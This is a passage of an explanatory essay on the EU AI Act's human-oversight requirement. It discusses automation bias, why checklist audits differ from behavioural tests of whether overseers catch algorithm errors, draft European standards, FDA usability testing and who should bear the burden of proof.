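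This allows more automation than many oversight laws do. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the decision is routine and the algorithm is good. That fits the experiments in which people overrode a better algorithm. But Article 22 of the GDPR would prohibit full automation of many such decisions unless an exception applied. People can also disagree about which column a decision belongs in, and no experiment can settle that. For example, a county that wants a risk score can call child protection a prediction problem, while its critics call it a judgment about families.

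If the table allows for both people and an algorithm, the agency needs experimental evidence that they work well together. Developers would first test several designs on laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap. Developers and governments would then test the best designs on practitioners. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could supervise it as planned.

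An algorithm can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Dane County's risk score would have failed Green's test because it didn't improve the commissioner's decisions, even though he was a capable overseer.

The tests on laypeople are more questionable. Volunteers reading a short summary of each case couldn't have heard the call or searched the records, so they would probably have missed the errors that Allegheny's workers corrected. The county might then have dropped a design that worked. Green accepts that an agency could test only practitioners, which would be wiser for jobs that depend on information only practitioners have.

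The agency would then publish its case for public review. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and explains how it took them into account. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would monitor how staff use it, for example by checking whether their overrides show racial disparities.

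### The same hospital, with a checklist and with a test

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can test whether overseers catch errors.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool, similar to an example from Gaube and colleagues, that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist then makes the diagnosis. The left column of the table adapts three items from the sample checklist by Langer and colleagues. The findings are invented.

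| Checklist item | What an auditor finds | What a test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers know that they tend to trust AI too much | Every radiologist has signed a form about automation bias | Radiologists miss 60% of bleeds when the AI reports none, but only 25% of the same bleeds without AI |
| Training enables overseers to understand the system's limits | Every radiologist has a certificate | They miss as many errors on the types of scan covered in the course as on other types |
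| There is a stop button | The button works | Nobody presses it during a simulated week in which the AI gets steadily worse |

The auditor would pass the hospital on all three items, even though the radiologists often follow the AI's mistakes. But a regulator who requires tests also has to decide what counts as passing. Suppose the AI misses a bleed in 4% of scans and is right about the rest, and the radiologists reverse 5% of its correct results. By the break-even rule, they would lower accuracy from 96% to 92.8%, but they would still reduce harm if a missed bleed did more than three times as much harm as a false override.

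Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, auditors reviewing a system afterwards could justify whatever the company did as the "best possible" option. A pass mark set in advance would prevent this.

### What the European standard may require

Most companies will probably try to comply with Article 14 by following a technical standard. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that providers who follow it comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The European Ombudsman notes that the Commission must first verify that the standard meets those requirements. The standard's wording could therefore determine whether a checklist is enough to comply with Article 14.

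The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and says the public enquiry ends on 7 October. The draft's contents list has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. A third covers keeping the people who review biometric matches independent of one another, which Article 14 barely addresses.

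The drafters have therefore gone beyond Article 14 by including testing. But the two clauses on automation bias take up less than a page, and a clause on testing doesn't guarantee evidence about behaviour. A provider could give overseers a questionnaire about their trust in AI and call it a test for automation bias. The final standard would produce useful evidence only if it required providers to test people like the future overseers with both correct and wrong outputs, and to count how many wrong outputs they accept and how many correct ones they reject.

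BSI, the British standards body, says the draft *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Hospitals and agencies that buy a finished system are not its main audience, although they decide how much time an overseer has for each case.

### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, which courts can establish, as they do with intent in criminal cases. But this awareness is meant to reduce bias, so a court would probably also want to know whether automation bias had occurred.

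A single decision will rarely show automation bias. A radiologist who missed a bleed after the AI reported none might have missed it anyway. The court would need evidence from many decisions, or from an experiment that recreated the radiologist's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect such an experiment to be too slow and expensive. A standard test of automation bias would be cheaper, but nobody knows whether a reliable one is possible. Psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour.

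Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the most practical evidence for now is an expert's review of the records, the instructions and the working conditions. The court would be relying on something close to a checklist. A test done before the dispute would give it better evidence, which is a good argument for requiring such tests.

A provider might reply that it only had to make awareness possible, and that a paragraph in the manual did so. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If they are right, the law already requires more than a warning, but companies still don't know how to prove they have complied.

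Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act divides responsibility badly. It mentions automation bias only among the duties of the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the deployer controls workload, training and the choice of staff, which also affect how much people rely on a system. So they argue that the deployer's duty to appoint competent, trained and properly supported overseers should include dealing with automation bias.

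This is sensible, but two responsible parties can blame each other. One solution would be to have each prove something specific. The provider could show that typical radiologists catch a stated share of errors if they have at least two minutes per scan. The hospital would then have to show that its radiologists get that much time and catch about the same share.

Laux and Ruschemeier also want the standards to refer to current research on how people use AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. This would make it harder for a company to rely on a safeguard that experiments had already shown to be inadequate. They describe testing every oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

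Laux and Ruschemeier also point out a gap in the Act. Providers can decide for themselves that some systems are not high-risk, for example because the system isn't meant to influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then doesn't apply, even though automation bias could make that review a formality. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before they claim this exemption.

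### What regulators ask of medical devices

Some regulators already ask manufacturers to test how people use their products, as well as the products themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends a final test for devices, such as drug pumps, that could cause serious harm if used wrongly. At least 15 people from each group of users should take part, so a pump for both nurses and patients needs at least 30 participants. They receive realistic training and carry out every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Researchers record their mistakes and ask them what went wrong. The manufacturer then has to consider whether a better design could prevent those mistakes.

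Fifteen people are enough to find most design faults, but far too few to measure a detection rate. In a study by Laura Faulkner (2003), which the guidance cites, random groups of 15 users found on average 97% of the known problems with a piece of software. But if eight of 15 radiologists noticed a planted error, the share of all radiologists who would notice it could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Even if all 15 noticed it, as many as 18% of all radiologists might miss it.

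These tests also mostly examine whether people can operate a working device. A nurse passes by entering the prescribed dose correctly, even if she would never notice the pump recommending a wrong one. A session of an hour or two can't show how closely she will watch the pump after a year without problems.

Other FDA guidance covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, and recommends comparing how well doctors read images with and without it. This comparison tests whether the software helps doctors, but not necessarily whether they reject its mistakes. Medical devices are a good precedent for requiring behavioural tests before a product goes on sale, but a test of oversight would need to include wrong outputs and more participants.

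### Can small organisations afford this, and how long do results last?

Testing may cost less than it sounds. Suppose 40 caseworkers each spend three minutes on each of 50 old cases, ten of which have a wrong score. That takes 100 hours of staff time. If the caseworkers differ from one another as much as in the earlier example, the result would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. Preparing the cases and analysing the results would add to the cost, but this is a reasonable expense for software that will influence thousands of decisions.

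A town with four caseworkers couldn't run such a test alone. The provider could run it once with staff from several customers, and a regulator could publish test cases and methods. Langer and colleagues point out that vague requirements also burden small businesses, which may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply. A clear test could reduce that uncertainty.

Results from a shared test may not apply elsewhere. Radiologists in a quiet teaching hospital may catch errors that exhausted colleagues on a night shift miss. A software update may change the kinds of mistake the system makes. These are good reasons not to treat a test result as permanent proof that oversight works, but they are at least as strong an objection to Article 14, which relies on measures that providers choose in advance and don't have to test.

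Providers could test at several sites, and each hospital could then plant a few errors every month. A few errors won't give a precise detection rate, but over a year they would show whether oversight had collapsed. After a major update, the provider could repeat the test with mistakes that the new version makes. If the software changes too often for this, the hospital could keep using the last version that passed.

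Even when nobody agrees on the right decision, tests can still check whether staff catch undisputed errors. If an agency can't describe any error its staff should catch, it has no basis for promising that they will catch errors. Green's table also limits the problem, because decisions without an agreed answer usually need discretion, and he would leave those to people unless research showed that an algorithm helped.

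### Could demands for evidence delay regulation?

Tobacco companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the evidence against smoking was incomplete. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), use this history to warn that calls for evidence can protect an industry from regulation. They add that governments that demand too much proof before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They want early rules that help produce evidence, such as duties to document AI systems and let outsiders assess them.

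In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should reflect scientific understanding rather than hype, and that it should also help produce evidence faster. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want governments to make evidence easier to get, though Casper and colleagues worry more about rules that come too late, and Bommasani and colleagues about rules with a poor scientific basis.

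Who has to produce the evidence matters more for oversight. Green would require it from the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency couldn't use the algorithm without it, so it would have a reason to find out quickly whether oversight works. If legislators have to prove that a rule is necessary before they pass it, companies can carry on as before and gain from every delay.

The EU came close to giving companies such a reason to wait. The Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The proposal included a final deadline, but until then companies would have gained from slow work on the standards. The final law has fixed dates instead.

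A company could also cite the experiments in which oversight failed as a reason to abolish Article 14, but those experiments don't justify letting an algorithm decide alone unless the algorithm is good enough without oversight.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Most oversight arrangements are untested, so the outcome often depends on what the law presumes. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. The agency is in the best position to test this because it controls the software, the staff and the records, whereas a family that suffers a needless investigation has no way to run such a test.

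The best objection to requiring proof is that decisions made without algorithms have rarely passed such a test either. Suppose a county's caseworkers get 150 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and would get only 120 wrong with a new algorithm. If the county handles 10,000 calls a year and spends two years testing the algorithm before using it, the delay causes 600 avoidable errors. If the algorithm would instead have raised errors to 180 per 1,000, the delay prevents 600. A strict burden of proof therefore protects people from bad algorithms but also keeps good ones from them.

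A short trial on some of the county's cases would reduce that drawback. The county could first test practitioners on old cases, then use the algorithm in a random share of new ones and stop if decisions got worse. The county would still bear the burden of proof, but it wouldn't have to wait for perfect evidence.

Until the evidence exists, agencies could follow a simple rule and assume that overseers add nothing. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would ask whether the algorithm would still be acceptable if staff approved every output. The county algorithm in the earlier example would have failed this test, whatever the vendor promised about oversight, because it made more errors than the caseworkers. If it had done better than the caseworkers, the county could have used it and kept the overseers, but would have had to check that their overrides weren't making the results worse. This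 rule is less demanding than Green's proposal because an agency can apply it before anyone has tested the overseers.

Systems already in use need a different rule, since agencies can't test them before adopting them. Under the AI Act, some public authorities have until August 2030 to comply with Article 14. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers practical recommendations until the European standards are ready. Governments could use the time before the 2030 deadline to require tests of existing systems, starting with those that can do the most harm. An agency that had no results by the deadline would have to stop telling the public that its staff correct the algorithm's mistakes, and would have to justify using the algorithm without relying on that claim.
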